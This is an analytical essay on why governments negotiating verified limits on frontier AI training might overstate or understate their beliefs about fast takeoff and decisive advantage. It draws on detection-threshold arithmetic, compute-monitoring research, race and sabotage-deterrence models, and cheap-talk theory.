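# Strategic misrepresentation of beliefs about AI takeoff in verification negotiations

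## Why does it matter what a state believes about the decisiveness of AI?

Governments that negotiate limits on advanced AI will have to decide how closely to check on one another, which depends partly on what a secret lead in AI would be worth. Fairly loose checks would do if a government that cheated stood to gain only a modest commercial edge, but not if it could end up dictating terms to every other country. Each government knows better than its rivals which of these cases it believes is closer to the truth, and may see an advantage in claiming to believe something else. Strategic misrepresentation here means stating a belief one does not hold in order to change what others do.

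There is no public record of a negotiation over verified limits on frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). The evidence therefore comes from formal models, the history of arms control, and the conduct of the United States and China, two countries without which such an agreement would achieve little.

### Takeoff and decisive advantage

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff takes months or less. The usual reason for expecting one is that AI systems may learn to do AI research, after which each generation would help build the next. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) suggests that such a loop could produce substantially superhuman systems in months or a few years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a formal model of a pause between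 two rival powers, assumes that it takes 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with half of that progress coming in about the last three months.

A decisive advantage is a lead in AI large enough for its holder to impose its will on rivals and keep them from catching up. A fast takeoff makes such a lead more likely but does not guarantee it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) names two conditions for a decisive advantage. The jump in military capability has to be very rapid, because rivals who face gradual improvement can start their own projects and keep rough parity. The jump also has to defeat nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still credibly threaten nuclear retaliation does not have to accept anyone's terms.

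In *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario in which AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. A decade later, the field would have made a century's worth of ordinary advances, and missile submarines, which deter because nobody can find them, might no longer be safe. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) are more doubtful that AI could give a state a decisive advantage. The state would have to reduce the harm it expects from retaliation below the level it would regard as disastrous, which requires many demanding technical conditions to hold. But they also point out that the prospect may frighten foreign governments enough to take preventive action even if such an advantage is impossible, so negotiators would have to deal with the belief whether or not it is true.

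### How a limit on training could be checked

The reference case in *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) is a deal between the United States and China under which each must declare in advance any AI training run above a set amount of computation, and may carry it out only under monitoring. A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, the number of elementary arithmetic operations. Scher and colleagues propose a stricter treaty that would monitor runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban those above 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so their treaty would ban a new run of that size.

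Verification is any process that lets the parties judge each other's compliance. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide it into confirming that operators described their declared computing accurately and confirming that nobody did undeclared computing, in either known or hidden data centres. Nuclear inspectors likewise check declared stocks of nuclear material and look for secret facilities, as Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes.

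Inside a known data centre, a verifier could get evidence from security features on the chips, taps on the network between them, power meters, and the people who work there. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) estimates how well a power meter could detect training. Large training runs alternate between heavy computing and communication about once a second, which creates a regular pattern in the facility's power use. In the paper's simulations, a meter outside the operator's control detected at least 96% of undisguised runs within a five-minute window. The best disguise found hid up to 73% of such windows, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. The data did not come from a real multi-chip facility, so these figures only indicate what may be possible.

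Hidden sites are harder to monitor than declared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that a facility with the power of about 10,000 H100s (a standard Nvidia AI chip) is mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal it, because it draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. At a tenth of that size, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and at a hundredth, the facility fits in a 12-metre container. If a state actively conceals its sites, they cannot rule out hidden ones of even 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. This limits how much reassurance the power-meter result can give, because a state that cheats will take the route with the lowest chance of discovery, and even an excellent meter on a declared data centre cannot detect a cluster in an unmarked warehouse.

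Most of the tools needed to verify an AI agreement do not exist yet. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) rates rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after about five years of serious effort. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) finds that most of the methods it surveys need years of research before they can be used, though giving inspectors physical access can often make up for missing technology. In 2026 IFP, an American think tank, was still recommending that somebody build a fully verifiable data centre. A limit on computation also becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. That is one reason to restrict research as well as training, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*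 (2026) catalogues 28 ways of checking such restrictions, some of them aimed at covert projects.

The detection probability, written *d* below, is the chance that others find a given violation in time to respond. The verification standard is how likely and how quick detection must be for an agreement to count as adequately checked. Instruments and inspectors determine the detection probability, but governments choose the standard. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, and that no seismologist had produced either number. Each number was a political judgment about how much doubt to accept.

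### When cheating does not pay

A simple calculation shows what that judgment has to take into account. Let *G* be what a state gains by cheating undetected, compared with complying, and *L* what it loses if others catch it. With detection probability *d*, cheating is worth (1 − *d*)*G* − *dL* on average. It does not pay when that sum is zero or less, which rearranges to

*d* ≥ *G* / (*G* + *L*)

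Suppose a state caught cheating loses 8 units through sanctions, reduced trade and a rival resuming its own programme. If undetected cheating brings an ordinary gain (*G*) of 2, a 20% chance of detection is enough to deter it. If it brings a decisive advantage worth 200, deterrence requires a 96% chance. No state knows which gain it would get, so *G* is an average of the two, weighted by the state's own estimate of the odds. The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them.

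| Chance the would-be cheater gives to a decisive outcome | Expected gain from undetected cheating | Detection needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 20% |
| 1% | 4 | 33% |
| 10% | 22 | 73% |
| 50% | 101 | 93% |
| 100% | 200 | 96% |

The detection rate needed to deter a state rises by 40 percentage points as its estimated chance of a decisive outcome goes from 1% to 10%, but by only another 20 points from 10% to 50%. Two governments could therefore both describe a decisive outcome as unlikely and still require very different detection rates to deter them. With these payoffs, a system that caught 87% of violations, the rate in Kimpson and colleagues' simulation of disguised runs, would deter a state only if that state put the chance of a decisive outcome below about 26%.

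Gan derives the same condition in a more elaborate way. In his example, a country gets 2.5 from mutual restraint, 3.2 from a secret advance that goes unanswered, and 1.0 if its rival finds out in time and restarts its own programme. The gain from cheating is therefore 0.7 and the loss from detection is 1.5, so the probability of detection needed to deter cheating is 0.7/(0.7 + 1.5), or about 32%.

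Gan's version shows a weakness in the table, which holds the penalty at 8 however large the prize becomes. In his model, a cheat who is caught ends up in an open race with a higher risk of catastrophe. That risk also threatens the cheat's own share of whatever AI turns out to be worth, so the penalty grows with the stakes. Doubling the value of strategic control in his formulas, from 4 to 8, raises the required chance of detection from 32% to 50%. With his other numbers unchanged, it never passes 70%, however high that value goes. The table is closer to reality if a violation leads to trade sanctions, which do not get worse for the cheat because the prize was large. Gan's model is closer if a violation leads to a dangerous race, since the cheat then has more to lose when the prize is larger.

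The formula's bigger assumption is that detection comes before the cheating state can use its lead. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) likewise rests deterrence on the retaliation that detection makes possible, but a state that already holds a decisive advantage has no retaliation to fear. At that point *L* is close to zero, and the accuracy of the finding no longer matters. Daley writes that a regime "provides information, not a warning" when it discovers a prohibited run after the model has been trained and copied.

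Gan measures the response window, the period in which a country can still act on a secret advance. In his example, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up if it broke out at the start of a pause. Two years later it would need only 5.7 months, because computing power keeps growing while the agreed frontier stands still. Monitoring that has a 32% chance of detecting cheating within 12 months has only about a 17% chance within 5.7 months. Someone who expects a lead to become usable within three months should put the chance of timely detection at around 9%. A state that believes in fast takeoff therefore sees more to gain from cheating and a lower chance that the same monitoring will detect it in time.

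### Temptation and exposure

The *G* in the formula is what the country that might cheat expects to gain from cheating, given its own beliefs about AI. The more it expects to gain, the more closely others need to watch, whatever they believe about AI themselves. Suppose an inspecting government thinks a decisive outcome has a 1% chance and builds a system that catches 33% of violations, as the table suggests. That system would deter a rival that shared this estimate, but a rival that puts the chance at 50% would still expect a net gain of about 65 units from cheating.

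The same belief also affects how much a government expects to lose if a rival cheats undetected, and so how closely it wants to watch others. A government that expects to lose a lot will probably want more monitoring than is needed to make cheating a bad bet, because a rival may miscalculate or judge the odds differently and cheat anyway. At Gan's 32% detection rate, a country that does break out still succeeds 68% of the time. Cutting that to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, which neither country would pay for at the prices he assumes. The most monitoring they would accept catches about half of all breakouts at the start of the pause, and fewer later on.

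In Gan's payoffs, a state that believes AI is more decisive has both more to gain from breaking out and more to lose from waiting. When the value of strategic control doubles from 4 to 8, the gain from an unanswered breakout rises from 0.7 to 2.1, and the loss to the country left waiting, compared with mutual restraint, rises from 1.9 to 3.7.

A government that tells its counterpart it thinks AI will be decisive is explaining why it needs to inspect the other side closely. If the counterpart believes this, it also learns that the speaker has a lot to gain by cheating and needs close inspection too. A government that plays AI down signals that it has less need to inspect the other side and less to gain by cheating. Whether a government would rather overstate or understate its belief depends largely on whether it cares more about inspecting the other side or avoiding inspection itself.

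A state may have little temptation to cheat, though, and still be highly exposed to cheating by others. This is true of a country too far behind to gain a usable lead by cheating, however decisive it thinks AI will be. Fear of losing control of the technology has a similar effect. Katzke and Futerman argue that the speed needed for a decisive advantage also makes loss of control most likely, so informed states would prefer mutual restraint and would race only if they expected others to. A government that accepted this would see little to gain from a secret project of its own but would still fear one elsewhere. Daley is less hopeful about the leading state. He writes that if a large enough lead is durable and decisive, warning others weakens it, and the leader has no reason to join a monitoring scheme. Which argument applies depends on whether the leader expects to keep control of what it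 builds, and other states can't infer that just from its saying that AI is decisive.

### Why the belief is hard to check

A state's belief here means the view its leaders would act on. Outsiders see little of what that view rests on, which may be classified assessments, confidential briefings about unreleased models, or one adviser's influence.

A belief about decisiveness also differs from capability and intention, the two things that intelligence services usually try to establish about a rival. Capability is what a state can do, and much of it is physical. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Intention is what a state plans to do. A belief about decisiveness is an expectation about what would follow if somebody got ahead, and two states with identical chips and equally peaceful plans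 can hold different beliefs. Patell and Guest base their proposal on the difference between belief and intention, because a state might be sure that it was about to gain overwhelming power and still resolve not to use it to threaten other countries' survival.

Even full knowledge of a rival's capability would not settle whether its advantage is decisive, as a scenario in Gan's model illustrates. Suppose the country that is behind cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and nobody responds. After a year it overtakes the leader, which has stopped advancing. But its research is slow, and once the leader restarts on schedule, the leader still reaches the final milestone first, in month 39.6. Two governments could agree on every number in the model and still disagree about whether the cheat ever held a decisive advantage. One might think a temporary lead is enough to disable a rival's defences,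 while the other might think only reaching the final milestone first matters.

A listener also cannot test a stated belief against expert opinion, because honest experts disagree so widely. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures and met nobody who was confident of predicting how AI would turn out. One of them, retired US Air Force general Jack Shanahan, described decision-makers caught between claims that "this will end the human race" and that "this can't add 4 digit numbers". Close collaborators also disagree. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, sets out a detailed plan for the American and Chinese governments to delay superintelligence by ten years. In *Additional research for Plan A*, the group reports that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing it, and that they remain substantially uncertain.

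A photograph can expose a government that misstates how many missiles it has. It is harder to expose a government that privately puts the chance of a decisive outcome at 50% but says 1%, or the reverse, because a serious analyst might sincerely defend either figure. On the payoffs above, the difference between those two figures is the difference between catching a third of violations and catching more than nine in ten. Later events would not necessarily expose the lie either. If AI did prove decisive, a government that had said 1% could say that it had been wrong, like many others, and its rivals could not easily show that it had known better.

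## When does a state gain by overstating its belief, and when by understating it?

A government overstates its belief about AI when it tells others that a decisive advantage is more likely than it privately thinks, and understates it when it says the advantage is less likely. It does either to change how some listener acts, whether that is a rival in the negotiations, an ally, a legislature or a company. Most such statements become public, so all these listeners hear roughly the same claim, and a claim that gets the government what it wants from one may hurt it with another.

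### What overstating can win

The most obvious gain from overstating is closer inspection of a rival. The government says that it can't tolerate a secret lead, the rival accepts more inspectors to keep the talks going, and the government gets more certainty than its real worries would justify. Persuading the rival of the danger might also make it more willing to accept inspection. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that states are less protective of their sovereignty when they believe more strongly in large-scale AI risk, and points to the intrusive nuclear inspections that states accepted because they feared nuclear war. But the rival will probably ask for reciprocal inspection, under which every party accepts the same checks that it demands of others. The government then has to let the rival into its own data centres in return for the extra certainty.

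A government that is behind in AI could exaggerate its fear of cheating to place its experts where they might learn how the leader trains its models. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the civilian and military uses of AI are so intertwined that monitoring would have to reach deep into a state's military and economic secrets. A fairly good test of the other side's motive is to offer a less revealing instrument, such as a power meter outside the building. A government that rejects a meter with the same detection rate probably wants something besides detection, though it may sincerely distrust a device that nobody has tried on a large real facility.

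A government that doesn't want an agreement, but also doesn't want the blame for refusing one, can say that AI is so decisive that only near-certain detection will do. Koopmanschap and Barten's work suggests that nobody can offer that against concealed sites, so the talks fail over verification and the government can say that it tried. The manoeuvre is hard to expose because a sincerely frightened government would make the same demand. It backfires if the rival offers all the access demanded, or if verification improves, because the government must then accept a deal it never wanted or find a new objection.

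A state may also want compensation for staying out of a race, and the more it claims to expect from AI, the more it can ask for in exchange. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models such a bargain. Two competitors do research period by period, and the first to reach a transformative form of AI gains a great deal at the other's expense. The leader can share some of its discoveries if the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar trade, in which states that renounced nuclear weapons got help with civilian nuclear power.

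In Stafford and Trager's model, sharing technology can sustain a deal where money would not. Shared technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, so the leader has a continuing reason to honour the bargain. If the leader paid a lump sum instead, the laggard could take it and keep racing. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop once it was too far ahead for the laggard to catch up, and the laggard, foreseeing this, would refuse the deal at the start. They find that technology-sharing deals can hold even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

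If ordinary advances in AI bring only small benefits, the leader can persuade a laggard to stay out of the race if the laggard is far enough behind. If those benefits are larger and the reward for finishing first is also high, a deal is possible only when the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. The basic model gives both players full information, so neither can lie about the size of the reward, but it suggests where a lie would work. A country too far behind to threaten anyone can't get better terms by overstating AI's value. A closer one might, but overstating also gives the leader reason to wonder whether it should share technology with such an eager competitor.

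A state can gain at home by overstating its belief, even when nobody is negotiating. If a government tells its legislature that whoever leads in AI will dominate, the legislature may fund chips and power stations, and allies may agree to restrict their exports. But rivals hear the same claim, and may not be able to tell whether the government believes it or is only using it to win funding.

### How an overstated belief can start a race

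If the rival comes to share the belief, it may decide to race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) gives a simple condition for when this happens. Two countries each choose between a careful and an accelerated programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military work. The first to succeed gets *A*, the second gets *B*, and both lose *c* if either accelerates, because haste makes a catastrophe more likely. If only one country accelerates, the careful one still finishes first with probability *x*, which is less than 0.5. Accelerating against a careful rival therefore raises a country's chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, and this increase is worth (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

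When that amount is greater than *c*, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual care. When it is smaller, mutual care is stable as long as each country expects it of the other. Suppose *x* is 0.2, the shared cost is 15, and the gap between first and second place is worth 40. A country that accelerates gains 12 and loses 15, so it holds back. If the other country persuades it that the gap is worth 60, it expects to gain 18 and accelerates. The other country then does best to accelerate too, since it will bear the shared cost either way.

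Claims that AGI will arrive soon can do similar damage. Abraham and colleagues also model a game of many rounds, in which both countries earn ordinary returns from AI until AGI arrives. When the prize for finishing first outweighs the danger, the prospect of those returns can still hold the countries back, but it has less effect the sooner they expect AGI. Abraham and colleagues assume throughout that both countries see the prize and the risks identically, so their model can't represent deception itself, but it can show how a country would act on a false belief after accepting it.

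*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes an older model in which teams also choose how many safety precautions to take. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between zero and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is skill minus safety, wins. Its AI works safely with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone. A parameter called enmity measures how bad it is to lose. At an enmity of 0.5, a rival's safe success is worth half as much to a team as its own, and at 1 it is as bad as a disaster.

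Convincing a rival that AI will be decisive in effect raises its enmity, because it expects to lose more by coming second. With two teams, a *μ* of 1 and everyone's skill public, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 42% chance of disaster at an enmity of 0.5 and a 67% chance at 1. The formulas use the same enmity for both teams, so they fit best where the exaggerating state comes to believe its own claims or where each side's fear increases the other's. Still, a government that exaggerates to get a stricter treaty may make its competitor more reckless, and it would also suffer in a disaster.

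Inspection can add to the danger, because rivals learn from it how close they are. With an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2, the same formulas give no risk of disaster if teams know nobody's skill, including their own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own skill and 42% if all skills are public. When skills are private, only weak teams skimp on safety, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. But even a strong team skimps on safety when skills are public and it sees another team just behind it.

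Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, qualify this result by adding luck. The higher score always wins in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but here a parameter called decisiveness sets how reliably better performance leads to victory. Decisiveness in this sense does not measure what the winner can do to the loser, which is closer to enmity. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads reliably win. Otherwise openness helps, because a state that can see it is far behind stops competing. They also expect states that anticipate fast research to see the race as more decisive.

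A government that overstates its belief in a fast takeoff to get deep inspections could therefore leave both sides believing that small leads win and knowing exactly how small the lead is. That does little harm while the agreement holds, but a good deal if it collapses. Checks that confirm a limit on training without revealing what the AI systems can do would carry less of this risk. In both models, the stakes are common knowledge and only capabilities are hidden, so applying them to false statements about the stakes is an inference.

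### The rival's own belief decides whether it cheats

Overstating also hurts a state by making it look tempted to cheat. On the payoffs in the first table, a government that claims to see a 50% chance of a decisive outcome but believes the chance is 1% implies that deterring it would take a 93% chance of detection, when 33% would be enough. If it then objects to verification that strict, its counterpart will suspect that it plans to cheat.

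The rival decides whether to cheat using its own estimate of the odds of a decisive outcome, so the speaker's belief does not deter it. If a verification system catches half of all violations, a rival that sees a 1% chance of a decisive outcome expects to lose about 2 units by cheating, and complies. If the speaker's warnings raise that estimate to 10%, the rival expects to gain about 7 units by cheating, and the same system is no longer adequate. A government that overstates its belief to get stricter checks therefore has to hope that its rival will accept the demand without accepting the reasons for it. To set a standard well, negotiators need to estimate what the other side believes, and the other side has every reason to influence that estimate.

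### What understating can win

A government that calls AI an ordinary commercial technology encourages its rival to conclude that light checks are enough. If it privately expects AI to give it a decisive advantage, it then faces checks designed for a government with much less to gain from cheating. But understating is only weak evidence of bad intentions, because a government with no plan to cheat may also want light checks to protect its companies' secrets and keep foreigners away from its military sites.

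Understating its belief can also help a state hide a secret programme. An intelligence service has less reason to search unmarked warehouses for chips if it thinks the rival government regards AI as a tool for office work. But a hidden cluster, once discovered, looks worse if its owner has spent years saying that such clusters hardly matter, and the reaction may be harsher than if the owner had said nothing.

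A third use of understatement is to slow the rival down. In the example built on Abraham and colleagues' condition, lowering a rival's estimate of the gap between first and second place from 60 to 40 makes it willing to hold back again. This could equally benefit a government that wants to race alone or one that wants both sides to stop. But rivals also hear from AI companies. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as writing that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". An American official who wanted to play down AI abroad would have to explain away statements like that.

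Understating also gives other countries less reason to withhold chips and equipment. A state that announces that AI will decide the balance of power gives them an argument for export controls, but it may be able to keep buying if it talks instead about using AI in factories and hospitals.

Understating its belief about AI also weakens a state's case for strict checks on others. If it calls AI an ordinary technology, its rival can ask why data centres need inspectors. The state can reasonably answer that it thinks AI is overrated but wants inspections because it suspects its rival disagrees. The rival will reply that it also thinks AI is overrated. Unless one of them can produce evidence of the other's real view, they will probably agree to light checks, which benefit a state that lied about its view.

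### Preventive attack and sabotage

The most serious reason to understate is fear of attack. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study preventive wars, which states start to stop others from becoming stronger. They argue that large and rapid shifts in power usually come from military investments that a state chooses to make, rather than from economic growth, as earlier theory had mostly assumed. If everyone can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. If the state can hide it, the state may hope to present its rivals with a finished weapon. The rivals know this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming. Debs and Monteiro find that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely states are to launch them against countries that are not arming at all. They illustrate this with the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003.

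In a simplified model, attacking makes sense when the chance that a secret project exists, multiplied by the harm it would do, exceeds what the attacker would lose by attacking. If the attacker would lose 20 units and a successful project would do 40 units of harm, the attacker has to be more than 50% sure that the project is real. If the project would do 200 units of harm, that threshold falls to 10%. A government that calls AI decisive raises the attacker's estimate of the harm. It also raises the attacker's suspicion, because it has revealed a motive for a secret project. Playing AI down can reduce both, but only if the attacker treats the government's statements as evidence.

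This risk depends little on whether AI could be decisive. James Fearon, in the same collection as Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI will not let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, partly because nobody could test such an attack in advance and partly because the defender could use decoys and other delivery systems. But like Patell and Guest, Karl Mueller points out in the same volume that leaders might attack out of fear anyway. A government that exaggerates AI's power for a small advantage in negotiations adds to that fear.

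In early 2025 Hendrycks and two co-authors proposed turning this danger into a deliberate system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. States would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed about to produce superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all thinking tasks. In defending the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja describe a series of increasingly severe interventions. The clearest trigger would be fully autonomous AI research. They expect superintelligence to follow months to years after that, which would leave rivals time to act. They hope that threatened states will come to prefer verification.

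A state that threatens to wreck another's data centres may overstate its belief that superintelligence would ruin it, because nobody will take the threat seriously unless the state seems convinced. The target has reason to understate its own belief, since it would rather seem to be building useful products of no great strategic importance.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the argument into three steps and estimates the probability of each, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happens, he gives a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance that all three steps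 hold is therefore about 25%.

Each of Delaney's three steps involves what one government thinks the other believes. He notes that influential people in China seem more doubtful than their American counterparts that current methods lead to superintelligence. He also thinks the United States might take Chinese threats for a bluff, because China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence. An alarmed Chinese government would have to overcome that reputation, perhaps by starting with small acts of sabotage. He adds that an American government expecting sabotage might decide not to race, or at least not to race visibly. The difference matters greatly to anyone trying to verify an agreement, because racing out of sight means a hidden project and a government with a strong motive to call AI unimportant.

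Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the proposal's threat might not deter, because a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on and hope. Jason Ross Arnold objects in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that the United States and China cannot watch each other's AI development well enough. They might miss a real advance, or mistake normal activity for a threat and attack needlessly. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, question whether either country could pull far enough ahead to dominate, since they are probably only months apart.

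Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Wildeford that automated research could quickly turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. They also reply that poor visibility is a problem in any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal. That is true, since a frightened state might resort to sabotage even without a doctrine that calls for it. But an announced policy of sabotage gives governments a more definite reason to hide their work and play down its importance, which makes visibility worse. The proposal's transparency measures are meant to counteract this, but whether they would depends on whether verified assurances come before sabotage. A state that expects sabotage first has good reason to start hiding its work now.

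Other researchers want to make attacks less rewarding. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry resilient enough to withstand them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of preventive threats. If sabotage would achieve little, a leading state has less need to disguise how much it expects from AI. However, Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see hardening AI development against sabotage as a drastic escalation. A leading state that builds bunkers for its data centres to reduce tensions may therefore convince its rivals that it is preparing to dominate them.

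### Sounding fearful but not tempted

A government would like to report high exposure, which justifies strict checks on its rival, and low temptation, which justifies light checks on itself. For two countries with similar capabilities and aims, these claims are inconsistent, because the lead each fears its rival could gain is one it could also gain itself. However much fear it expresses, a government that gives a decisive outcome a 50% chance and thinks its own secret project would do as well as its rival's has an expected gain of 101 units from undetected cheating.

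To make the combination believable, a government has to name some difference between itself and its rival, such as being far behind. Suppose a government thinks that AI has a 50% chance of being decisive but that its own secret project has only a 5% chance of getting a usable lead. Its chance of winning the decisive prize is then 2.5%, its expected gain is about 7, and a 46% chance of detection is enough to deter it. Deterring a rival near the front with the same view of AI takes a 93% chance. The government that is behind can therefore honestly ask for stricter checks on others than on itself. A leader cannot make this argument, and it weakens as a laggard catches up.

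A leading state is more likely to borrow Katzke and Futerman's argument and say that it fears losing control of the technology. Its rival can then ask why the same danger would not restrain everyone, and why strict inspections are needed at all. The leader has to answer that the rival underestimates the danger. That answer is coherent and may well be true, but it means claiming to understand the technology better than the rival does. It also becomes hard to maintain if the leader's own laboratories are automating their research as fast as they can.

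The last and weakest basis is a promise about intentions, in which a government admits that AI could bring dominance but says it would not use it. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that such a promise from the United States would reassure Russia, and Delaney finds it hard to imagine any advance commitment that would still bind a country once nobody could punish it. He mentions one possible exception, in which the United States trains its AI models to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a replacement without that safeguard. But he thinks it might not want to constrain itself that much.

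The combination fails most clearly when a government demands intrusive checks on its rival but refuses equivalent ones for itself. A state that is not tempted to cheat loses little by accepting inspection, apart from its secrets. But secrecy is a real concern in AI, so a government that is tempted to cheat can credibly cite it as a reason to refuse inspection.

### Leaders, laggards and the direction of the lie

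Which motives dominate probably depends on whether a state is ahead or behind and whether it wants an agreement. Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China, so the case of a leading state is realistic, but the predictions in the table are based only on incentives.

| | Wants an agreement | Does not want an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader** | Overstate, to get strict checks on the laggard | Understate, to avoid sabotage and keep the laggard from racing |
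| **Laggard** | Overstate, to raise the price of its restraint and get inspectors into the leader's sites | Understate, to avoid export controls and catch up quietly |

A leader that wants an agreement has a strong reason not to follow the table. It is the country closest to a breakout, so the more decisive it claims AI is, the less the laggard will trust it to stop. It would do better to exaggerate the shared danger than the prize for winning, because in Abraham and colleagues' condition a higher *c* makes mutual restraint stable, while a larger gap between *A* and *B* undermines it. But the laggard may see the leader's warnings of danger as an attempt to keep it in second place.

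The table is least reliable for a leading state that doesn't want an agreement. Staying quiet protects such a state from sabotage, but it may need to raise alarm to get money from its legislature and export controls from its allies. It may also prefer to let talks fail over an impossible verification standard, which again means overstating its belief. It will gain little by understating if its data centres are already visible from space and its companies boast about what they are building. Understating seems most likely from a leading state whose programme is well funded and not yet conspicuous.

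A laggard's best strategy depends on why it wants an agreement. If it hopes to trade restraint for technology, or is afraid of the leader, it should overstate its belief, provided that it is close enough for its threat to race to be believable. A laggard that wants a pause so it can catch up should understate its belief. In Gan's example, a long pause shortens the time the trailing country would need to catch up. A laggard with that plan wants an agreement with weak monitoring, and will get it more easily by sounding relaxed.

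Sounding calm can hurt a laggard that rejects an agreement, because the leader may conclude that the laggard hasn't grasped what superintelligence would mean, and race without much fear of interference. Calm therefore suits a laggard that expects to catch up by its own efforts. One that has given up on catching up gains more from sounding alarmed, since threats may be its only remaining way to slow the leader. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

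## Can a bare statement of belief carry any information?

A government that hears its rival call AI decisive or ordinary knows that the rival might have reasons to say either, whatever it believes. Most such statements are cheap talk, meaning that the speaker loses nothing by making them and nobody can check them. According to game theory, a sensible listener should ignore them only in some cases, depending on how far the two sides' interests diverge and who else is listening.

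### Why rational states do not simply tell each other

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asks why states fight even though war is costly. Two states that could foresee the result of a war would both do better to agree to it without fighting. In his example, two states bargain over $100. Either can instead go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is then worth $30 to each, so any split that gives both more than $30 is better. But if both are certain of winning, each values war at $80, and no split of the $100 will satisfy both.

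Each side knows things about its own forces and plans that the other does not. In principle they could share this knowledge, and they would then reach a common estimate and find a deal. Ignorance alone therefore can't explain the war, and something must also stop them from sharing what they know.

Fearon argues that the information states could share to avoid war also affects who gets the better deal. In his model, state A decides how much to take from state B without knowing how costly B would find a war. B can first announce how hard it would resist. If A took less after a tough announcement, B would make the toughest announcement available whether or not it meant to fight. A knows this, so it learns nothing from the announcement and makes the same demand whatever B says. The risk of war is the same as if B had kept quiet.

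Fearon finds this pattern in July 1914. The Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. This was true, but the Russians would have said the same thing if they had been bluffing, and the warning had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

His other case, the war between Japan and Russia in 1904, shows a different obstacle. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan was willing to compromise and might have got better terms by correcting the Russians' mistake. But the Russians had no reason to believe a boast about the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less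 likely to work.

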